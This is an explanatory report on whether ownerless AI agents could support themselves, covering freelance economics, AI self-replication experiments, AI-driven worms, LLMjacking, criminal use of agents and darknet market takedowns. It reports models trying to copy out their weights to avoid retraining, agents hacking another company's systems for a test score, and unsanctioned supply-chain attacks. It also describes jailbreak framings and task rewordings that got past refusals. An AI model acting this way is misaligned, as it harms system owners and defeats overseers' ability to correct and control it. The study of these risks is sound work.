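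Freelance work already shows signs of price competition. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rates became more useful. An ownerless agent with no track record might therefore get work more easily, but it would have to accept a low price.

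Demand is not shrinking everywhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for AI-related projects and new combinations of skills. It is less clear whether agents working alone could win these projects.

### Competing against agents with owners

Suppose two agents use the same model and sell the same service, but only one has an owner. The ownerless agent pays no dividends, so it can spend its whole surplus on growth. It may also avoid tax if the authorities cannot find anyone to bill. In the blogging example, a 25% tax on profit would take $8 of the $32 surplus, while a 10% tax on sales would take $20. Once competition has removed most of the profit, avoiding a profit tax saves little, but avoiding a sales tax could still let the agent undercut its rivals.

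An owned agent also has someone to sign contracts and open accounts for it. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease for Luna's store. Without a company or person behind it, Luna would probably have had no store. An ownerless agent would also struggle to open a bank account, because it has no legal identity, and it could not sue a customer who refused to pay. Marino and Juels describe products that let agents spend through ordinary payment networks, but those agents spend on behalf of a consumer.

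Smart contracts could replace some of this by releasing payment automatically when the agent delivers. They work best when software can check the delivery. Much of the work in the RLI is unsuitable because trained experts have to open the files and judge the quality by eye.

Access to good models is another problem. Closed models had the three highest scores on the RLI in October 2026. An ownerless agent might be able to buy access to one with cryptocurrency, but the developer could cut it off at any time. The agent would also have no owner to cover its bills in a bad month. Selling tokens, as Spore.fun's agents do, helps only while people want to buy them.

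In most lawful markets, then, an ownerless agent would probably lose business to an equally capable agent with an owner. Its best prospects are small digital jobs that software can check and markets where buyers don't ask who the seller is, many of which are illegal.

### Would the need for money lead to crime?

Qu and colleagues argue that an agent trying to maximize its revenue may discover that illegal or semi-legal activities pay better and gradually move into them, even if its developer never intended this. They say language models can already help with some of these activities, such as spam and phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information). Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes. Both papers argue from incentives, and neither tests its argument in an experiment.

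Crime would first have to pay better than lawful work after costs. In the smart-contract test, crime barely paid, and an ownerless agent would have to compete with human criminals and with agents working for them. But the agent would have fewer lawful opportunities to give up by turning to crime, and it would not face prison.

The population of agents could shift toward crime even if no individual agent changed its behavior. Suppose people release many agents, and only those that cover their costs can pay for copies. If the agents that break the law earn more, they will make up a growing share of the population. This requires some agents to be more willing to break the law than others, which is likely if they use different models and instructions.

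The main reply is that alignment training, which teaches a model to act according to its developer's rules and values, narrows what an agent will do even when crime pays better. Qu and colleagues accept this but expect the training to reduce the risk without removing it. Project Vend gives the reply some support. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to go ahead. They canceled the plan when another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The agents hadn't known about the law and stopped when somebody corrected them, but an ownerless agent might have nobody to correct it.

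The Hugging Face incident counts against the reply. OpenAI's agents had presumably received some alignment training and did not need money, yet hundreds of them helped break into another company's systems for a test score.

Alignment training may also make an agent less profitable. Anthropic suspects that many of its shopkeeper's problems came from training to be helpful, which made it too inclined to be nice when making business decisions. If a reluctance to cheat customers or break the law also reduces income, competition will favor agents without it. Someone who launches an agent on an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less, and an agent able to change its own tools might switch to whichever model earns the most. A closed model offers more protection because the person who launched the agent cannot alter the model's weights.

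## Can AI systems copy themselves onto other people's computers?

In tests, several AI models have broken into a computer and installed a working copy of a model there, and in a few cases the copy then did the same to another machine. But researchers had set up those computers, mostly with easily exploited flaws and nobody defending them, and it is unclear how well any model would do on the open internet. Copying itself is a way for an ownerless agent to survive and to save money, because it doesn't pay rent on computers it has broken into.

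### What copying requires

A copy needs a machine, the model's weights and the software that turns the model into an agent, such as its tools and instructions. Something then has to start the copy and check that it responds.

The model's weights are the largest part of an AI agent. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, take up about 119 GB, and running them requires a machine with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). The files that distinguish one agent from another can be much smaller. *Personality self replicators* points out that about 50 KB of text files define an OpenClaw agent, less than a two-millionth of the size of those weights. An agent could quickly copy only these files and connect the copy to a company-hosted model, but the company could then disable the copy by closing the account it uses.

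To copy itself onto another computer, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. Without them, it could only install an open-weight model instead.

### Ability and inclination

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw success in its self-replication tests rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Tests that tell a model to copy itself measure its ability but don't show whether it would try without being told. AISI had no evidence of models attempting to copy themselves spontaneously.

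Models have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers designed to provoke such attempts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another study the paper cites, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines.

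Newer models may be more likely to attack other people's systems. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks do not necessarily mean that a model will try to spread. The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into another company's systems but did little to prolong their own existence.

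Whether an agent is inclined to spread matters much less when a person tells it to, and each copy can pass the instruction on to the next. Safety training does little to prevent this in an open-weight model, because people can retrain it.

### From separate skills to a whole copy

The first strong claim came in December 2024, when *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that two AI systems, one driven by Meta's Llama, had replicated without human help. A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self replicating red line?*, found the task rather trivial. The model copied itself to another file system in about 30 steps, mostly writing code and using a command line. The researchers also ran few trials. The critique still accepted that the experiment showed some ability to self-replicate.

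AISI's 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, separately tests whether an agent can obtain a model's weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. In 15 of 20 task families, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of families fell to nine.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up copies that would last and to get model weights past realistic defenses, and they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake ID. AISI expected better image generation to improve that result considerably. An agent can also avoid the check by stealing a machine or renting one from a service that doesn't require it.

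RepliBench scored each skill separately, so a high score did not show that a model could combine them. Palisade Research, the organization behind Air and colleagues' study, tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs. An agent received one prompt to break into a server, find login details and install a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Each server had a single, easily exploited flaw.

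Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models copied themselves.

| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
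| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The rates without refusals are the better measure of ability. Refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's success rate, but they were inconsistent, and rewording the task as a contest or a safety test could get around the Qwen models' refusals.

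Most of the progress was in installing the copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in every run but transferred the weights in fewer than a quarter of them. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in but much better at every later step. The easy flaws therefore make the study a poor measure of hacking ability, but they do less to undermine its findings about copying.

Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it once on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The model spread to all three servers in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it.

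That chain was a single success, but a more controlled version measured how often an agent succeeds at each server. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each server would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. A real agent could keep trying unless somebody noticed.

### Running on stolen computers

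In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that used an AI agent to make its decisions. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws their makers chose in advance, so fixing those flaws could stop them. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. It spread across a network of Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices through weaknesses common in company networks.

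The worm's reasoning came from an open-weight model running on the machines it had taken over. Scientific American reported that the team used no proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so no such company could cut off the worm's access to its model. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" for people developing countermeasures.

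The experiment also changes the break-even calculation for an agent that has to support itself, because a worm running on hijacked computers pays nothing to run its model or rent a server. An agent that earns too little to rent machines might therefore be able to keep running this way. It would also be committing a crime against the owner of every machine it used, which would give many more people a reason to remove it.

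### Household devices

Computers with powerful GPUs are scarce and usually have attentive owners, but cheap household devices are common and often insecure. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report for Anthropic by Zhou and Freeman (2026), concludes that small models may be only months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

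*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. Researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

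Another experiment tested whether a worm could spread between computers. Researchers put it on one of eight cloud computers that they had set up to behave like Android devices, and told it to install a working model on the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When they left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

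Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He is right that it did not test whether the agents could break into computers. Also, no single model did everything. Gemma 4 ran on the TV boxes, and GLM-5.2 did the spreading on more powerful machines.

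Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and that replicators may be possible soon after. Such a model would still have to get past the logins that the tests left out. Anthropic also competes with the makers of open-weight models, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

### How much do the easy targets matter?

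Air and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had help. The servers had no web application firewall or intrusion detection system, they stored login details where real applications rarely would, and the agents knew which server to attack. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". That seems fair, but such a worm could still be hard to contain.

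A much harder break-in test came in December 2026 with Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a company network with strong security controls. The network has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compromised it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had reported only in April that a model had completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time, in three of ten attempts.

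This largely answers the objection that AI can exploit only the flaws that researchers plant for it. However, the test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and it tested whether they could break in, not whether they could install copies of themselves. Some real products also remain harder to exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones on real software and hardware, but none in the most difficult category.

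The models that are best at hacking, OpenAI's two Astra models, cannot copy themselves because OpenAI keeps their weights private. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if that gap held, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, and models that strong may need hardware that few targets have.

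An attacker could also use a closed model to break into computers and install an open-weight model on them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test. The closed model's developer could cut it off after noticing, but the open-weight copies would keep running. Any further spread would then depend on the open-weight model's skill.

Air and colleagues expect the main remaining bottleneck to be finding servers that are reachable from the internet and have both suitable GPUs and flaws that an open-weight model can exploit, but they did not test whether an agent could find them. The size of the weights is a smaller obstacle, since some agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine.

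### Self-replication in company safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies that set the safeguards a model must have based on its abilities. Both companies have reduced the role of self-replication in these policies, according to Air and colleagues, who traced the changes up to May 2026. Anthropic's policy first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its third level of safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not necessarily require those safeguards, and version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved self-replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

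The companies made these changes while success rates were rising. In partial defense, OpenAI still rates hacking ability, which self-replication on stolen machines depends on, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for it. But a hacking rating does not measure how well a model can install copies or keep them running, and Palisade found the largest improvement in installation. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* argues that companies should test models for the ability to enable such worms. In its small survey, experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this ability was widely available.

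Stricter policies at Anthropic and OpenAI would make their models harder to misuse, but would not affect open-weight models from other companies, such as Qwen and GLM.

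## What does AI change for criminal organizations?

AI lets a criminal group do more online with fewer people, but so far it has mostly made familiar crimes faster and cheaper. One person with an agent can now attempt extortion on a scale that used to take a team. AI helps much less with laundering money, moving drugs or threatening people in person. Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in autumn 2026, but there is little evidence on whether criminals are earning more.

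### What keeps criminal groups small

In the mid-1970s, the economist Peter Reuter and his colleague Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York. They found many small, short-lived businesses that mostly competed with one another, although official accounts said that a single powerful group controlled such markets (Reuter, 1985, *The Organization of Illegal Markets*). Some sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because they could not identify and coerce all their rivals.

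Reuter's explanation begins with the effects of making a trade illegal: courts will not enforce its contracts, the authorities can seize its assets, and everyone involved risks prison. Employees then become a serious danger to the business because they know so much about it. Police often let a minor offender go in return for evidence against a more important one, so every new recruit is a potential informer.

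The boss of an illegal business can pay high wages for loyalty, frighten employees into silence, hire relatives or make sure that each person knows very little. Each method either costs money or limits how many people the business can manage. A heroin wholesaler, for example, might have trusted workers come to a certain café every Thursday to get their instructions for that evening. Illegal businesses also struggle to borrow because they have no audited accounts, and they struggle to find reliable staff. One undercover officer told Reuter that he had risen quickly in an illegal lottery because he turned up on time.

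Reuter accepts that illegal markets can come under central control. He thinks one group probably controlled bookmaking in Miami at one time, through corruption and a monopoly on the wire service that bookmakers relied on. The evidence on organized crime is also thin. Reuter and Tonry (2020) point out that researchers can rarely survey its members, so much of the research still relies on journalism, court testimony and surveillance transcripts. Even so, the three effects of illegality apply to an online extortion group as much as to a 1970s bookmaker.

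### Which limits AI loosens

An agent can replace an employee who might inform on the boss, demand a share of the money or go to prison. This could save more than an ordinary wage, because criminal workers also expect payment for the risk they take. AI can also write fluently in languages nobody in the group speaks and supply technical skills the group lacks. Google found that sellers were offering criminals these tools by subscription, like ordinary business software, which made it cheaper to get started (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

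AI could change fraud a lot. Scam compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, hold large numbers of workers who spend their days messaging targets abroad. These workers are often victims of trafficking. If AI took over most of the conversations, a compound's operators would have fewer workers to guard and fewer who could escape and talk to the police. They might instead keep the same workers and use AI to contact more targets.

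However, AI can create a new kind of evidence, because a company that hosts a model can examine how customers use it and alert the police. A group that runs an open-weight model itself avoids this monitoring but has to pay for suitable hardware or steal access to it.

Other limits would remain. Someone still has to launder stolen money, often through accounts in other people's names. According to Reuter, the price of heroin could rise as much as 100-fold between production and final sale, and most of the cost was pay for distributors. An AI agent could plan their deliveries, but people would still have to carry the drugs.

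Violence also requires people to carry it out, and a reputation for it attracts police attention. Reputation matters in online extortion too, because a victim has little reason to pay a group that is unlikely to restore the stolen files.

### Extortion with an AI agent

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a campaign of data theft and extortion. The agent helped to find weaknesses, collect login details and break into networks in several countries. According to the security company ThreatDown, Anthropic concluded that AI could give one person the impact of a criminal team. SmarterArticles reports that the campaign hit 17 organizations and that some demands exceeded $500,000. It also reports that the criminal's own setup work took about 20 minutes, but that figure probably leaves out much of the preparation.

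The case fits Reuter's theory well. The criminal apparently needed no accomplices who could inform the police, but depended on a company that could detect and publicize the activity.

A later case suggests that giving AI agents more independence does not guarantee criminals more money. On July 1, 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed that an attacker it called JADEPUFFER had used an autonomous agent to explore a victim's systems, steal login details and move through the network. The motive was probably financial. But another security company, ZeroFox, judged that the attack software such agents produced was still unreliable and would probably lead to failed extortion demands.

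### The agent that hijacked AI models

The security company Symantec described another agent on October 21, 2026. Symantec's researchers had put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI model. The agent's operators mistook it for a real one and sent it their full instructions, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*.

The model's instructions were to search the internet for targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools and, in what the operators called "Skynet" mode, could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. Security researchers call the use of stolen AI access *LLMjacking*. As with the Toronto worm, somebody else pays to run the model. LLMjacking also hides the operators, who have no AI account of their own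 for a company to close.

The human operators did most of their work beforehand. They assembled the tools, chose the goal and wrote text designed to make a commercial model ignore its safety rules. One part of the text described reading passwords and secret keys as ordinary programming work. Another cast the model as a fictional companion who would betray the operator by refusing. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an operator could then give the model a goal and leave it to plan the attack.

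A day after the instructions arrived, the decoy received a script for mining Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. The income would presumably have gone to the operators, so the agent had an owner, though a hidden one.

It is much less clear whether the agent worked. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions") that there is no confirmed case of it breaking into a real target. The captured history included three attempts to find weaknesses in a legal training site, and none found anything usable. The decoy never carried out the instructions.

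The operators also exposed their whole plan by trusting a stranger's server, which was a decoy. Reuter observed that illegal businesses can't be sure of their suppliers' loyalty, and replacing human accomplices with a hijacked model did not solve that problem. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, so other people were clearly looking for exposed models too.

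### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com. AI probably contributed to many of the Japanese breaches, but the total covers all reported breaches of this kind, whether or not AI was involved.

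The FBI's December 5 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns that have targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests.

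Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free AI tool that security testers can use to look for network weaknesses. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. In one campaign, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to an earlier FBI alert reported in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI said that the campaign was financially motivated and that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

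Some of the other attackers work for or alongside states. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud accounts, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). The autumn figures therefore do not measure how much crime for profit has grown.

Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes what AI changed in one attack. On September 22, the attackers typed commands by hand, made spelling mistakes and tried the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day they ran about 50 long scripts with no typing errors, some with comments that read like an AI model's reasoning. They used unfamiliar monitoring software to reach a second server within about ten minutes of first examining it.

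None of the techniques were new. The pauses between commands suggest that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting its answers back, although Symantec has only moderate confidence in this. Symantec saw no data theft or file encryption, so even this more successful attack may not have made any money. It was one of dozens of AI-assisted attacks Symantec had investigated since May, most of them in September.

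### Are criminals earning more?

Attack counts and extortion demands are poor guides to criminals' income, since attacks can fail, victims can refuse to pay, and criminals can demand any amount. Neither the FBI's warning nor Symantec's research on the retailer includes an estimate of what attackers earned.

The available figures mostly measure losses to victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for stolen access to AI models. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports costs of up to $1 million for some businesses. A thief who resells this access presumably has to charge much less than the normal price, and one who uses it for mining or failed attacks may earn very little.

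More criminals could also mean less income for each of them. Reuter argues that when newcomers can enter an illegal market freely, competition keeps earnings close to what people could make elsewhere. Thieves compete for victims rather than customers. Total criminal income could still rise if AI opened up targets that had been too small or too much work to attack.

### Faster crime or new kinds of group?

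Evidence on hacking methods suggests that AI mainly speeds up known crimes. According to The Hacker News, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found that attackers using AI agents relied on the same techniques and weaknesses, but worked faster and against more organizations at once. Anthropic compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and found a category for every one.

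Anthropic nevertheless argued that the catalogue leaves out what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. It has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack and changes its plan without human help. Others also expect a change in who commits these crimes. In July 2026, ZeroFox predicted that an unknown or little-known group, rather than one of the ten leading groups, would be behind the next ransomware campaign run by an agent.

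Reuter's theory suggests that both views could be right. It explains the size of a criminal group mostly by the difficulty of managing and trusting people, so a group could become much smaller without any new technique. The 2025 extortion case is the best evidence that this has begun, but one case cannot show how common such groups are. There is less reason to expect AI to produce large criminal empires, because it does not give criminals access to courts or protect their assets from seizure.

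Some police work would be harder against smaller groups, because police would have fewer members to recruit as informers. But a lone criminal has nobody to take over after an arrest, unless an AI agent can carry on the work.

### Agents that keep running after an arrest

There appears to be no documented case of a criminal group's agents continuing to work after police arrested its members. The closest case is ARTEX, a tool that remained in use after its developer removed it from GitHub on October 8 following reports of abuse. The Hacker News reported that 7,596 of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers or security testers, and people presumably installed most of the others.

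Symantec's mining agent suggests how a real case could arise. Once installed, mining software on hijacked computers could keep sending money to a wallet while the operators were in prison. The agent's instructions also included finding new targets and reinfecting computers it had already compromised. To do this, it would need a server that stayed online and a supply of exposed models, and it might lose either soon after the arrests. An agent with access to the wallet's keys could use the income to rent another server. The operators would still be legally responsible, so the agent would not be fully ownerless, but arresting them would not be enough to stop it.

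## How well do darknet markets and ransomware groups survive police action?

Police have closed many darknet markets, hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods, but buyers and sellers have usually resumed trading elsewhere within weeks or months. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, have also rebuilt after losing their servers. A takedown, any action by police, courts or companies to shut down a service or group, seems to do more lasting damage when it leads to arrests or gives criminals a reason to distrust one another. Neither would be easy to achieve against an ownerless agent.

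### How a darknet market works

A darknet market looks like eBay but runs on Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays to make the site and its users hard to locate. Customers pay in cryptocurrency, usually bitcoin. Vendors send drugs by post, so buyers must give an address to a stranger.

If a buyer or vendor cheats, the other can't go to court. Most markets therefore offer *escrow*, holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive, then paying the vendor and keeping a commission. Silk Road, the first large market, initially charged 6.23%, according to *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017).

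Escrow protects buyers from vendors, but it leaves the market's operators holding a lot of other people's money. Users call it an *exit scam* when the operators disappear with that money. A market can largely prevent exit scams by requiring two of the three parties (buyer, vendor and market) to approve each payment, but few people have used this option, perhaps because it is inconvenient.

Buyers also rate vendors. Bhaskar and colleagues collected data on more than 1.5 million drug sales and found that about 95–97% of ratings were positive. When 10% of a vendor's sales in a month received bad ratings, the vendor's sales were about 20% lower the next month. A vendor can take a good record to another market by using the same PGP key, a cryptographic key that proves two accounts belong to the same person.

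### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

The FBI shut down Silk Road in October 2013 and arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht. Shortly before the closure, Silk Road and three smaller markets together had about 14,000 drug listings. By April 2014, the markets that Bhaskar and colleagues tracked had about 32,000. A successor, Silk Road 2, had opened 34 days after the closure. News coverage of the arrest may also have attracted new customers.

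In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) followed five large markets for 41 weeks before the operation and 21 weeks after it, using customer feedback to estimate sales. Police closed three of the five, while Agora and Evolution stayed open.

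Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had not touched. They then recovered, and about two months after the operation they seemed to be twice as high as before it. Prices hardly moved, which is surprising because, in theory, drug dealers charge more when selling becomes riskier. Reuter, the economist who studied New York's bookmakers, helped develop that theory.

The effect on vendors depended on where they already had accounts:

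| Where the vendor sold before the operation | Selling on Agora or Evolution after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 89% |

The operation may have frightened most of the vendors in the first row into quitting, but vendors who returned under a new name or moved to a market outside the study would also count as having quit. The third row is easier to interpret. Vendors who already had an account on a second market mostly carried on, and an AI agent could prepare for a takedown in the same way. The data came from incomplete copies of the markets' pages, so the general trends are more reliable than the exact numbers.

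*Displacement*, the movement of buyers and sellers to another service after a takedown, is easier to see in payment records. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used bitcoin transactions to study 24 market closures between 2013 and 2019. Total trading volume recovered in a median of three days. Five days after a closure, 85% of the users who would normally have returned were active on another market. On average, about two-thirds of those who moved chose the same new market, often the largest one. The median user who moved had traded about $3,900, ten times as much as the median user who did not.

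The three-day figure is hard to reconcile with the nine-week slump after Onymous. ElBahrawy and colleagues calculated volume over whole weeks, so they could not determine the day it recovered, and they included large Russian markets that Onymous did not affect. Both studies still found that the trade recovered, mostly on markets that already existed.

### When the operators steal the money

Exit scams are a useful comparison because they close a market without police involvement. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, by then the largest market, disappeared with a reported $12 million or more.

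*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* compares the Evolution scam with Operation Onymous, using almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. The number of vendors fell by 627 after Onymous and by 910 after the scam. Neither event significantly changed the overall growth rate of vendor numbers. Evolution had grown rapidly after Onymous removed some of its competitors, so the larger fall after the scam does not prove that theft is more disruptive than police action.

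About half of the closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied were exit scams, so users had learned that any market might vanish, even without police action. This probably helps explain why they moved so quickly after police seizures. But police who seize a market can use its records to find its customers, which an operator who steals their money has no reason to do.

### The Hansa operation

In 2017 American and Dutch police tried to take advantage of users' tendency to move to another market when one closes. On July 5, Thai police arrested Alexandre Cazes, an alleged administrator of AlphaBay, and the FBI took the market offline without announcing it. AlphaBay had more than 200,000 customers and 40,000 vendors. Many users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police were already running in secret.

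The Dutch police controlled Hansa for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of personal messages, monitored about 1,000 transactions a day, and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). They then closed the market and announced what they had done.

In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) examined the effect on vendors by studying all 220 who joined the forum of a rival, Dream Market, that July and August. They used a search engine for darknet markets to match usernames and PGP keys with earlier accounts. About half of the vendors had come from AlphaBay alone, only 2% from Hansa alone and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable history.

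Some of that 40% may have been new to the business. But their number rose just after the Hansa announcement, when the arrival of identifiable Hansa vendors stalled. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many experienced vendors abandoned their names and keys, and with them their ratings and regular customers. A few who tried this gave themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

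The gap between AlphaBay and Hansa partly reflects their sizes. AlphaBay handled about nine times as much money over its lifetime, according to data from ElBahrawy and colleagues. The Dream Market study stopped after two months. It provides good evidence that the Hansa operation made vendors more cautious, but not that the operation reduced drug sales.

Secrecy also played a part in a later operation, when police seized Monopoly Market without announcing it, which gave them time to analyze its records. TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain analysis, reported that deposits to Western darknet markets had fallen by a third (*Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third*), but thought it was too early to tell whether the effect would last.

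### From Hydra to Operation TorNado

Hydra, which served mainly Russian speakers, was the second-largest market in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, with about $900 million in payments in and out by July 2019. In April 2022 German police seized its servers and about €23 million in bitcoin. Hydra had dominated the Russian-language trade, so its users had no equally large market to move to, and several successors competed for them. Closing a near-monopoly can therefore cause more disruption than closing one of several similar markets, but the Russian-language trade continued after Hydra closed.

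When a darknet market closes, its vendors may not move to its successor. After the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed, the 83 vendors studied in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* (2024) rejected its successor, Flugsvamp 4.0, and moved to Archetyp, a German-run market.

Police closed Archetyp in June 2025, when it had more than 17,000 listings, some for fentanyl. It was the latest in a series of operations by European authorities against large darknet markets, according to GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market*.

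This time the police also pursued the users. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, led to 354 arrests of vendors and buyers, many of whom had used Archetyp or four other markets that had already closed. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that police in the United States and Europe seized more than €210 million in cash and cryptocurrency. *Markt dicht, jacht open* ("Market closed, hunt open") (Lahousse, 2026) emphasizes that police first close a market and then work out who traded there.

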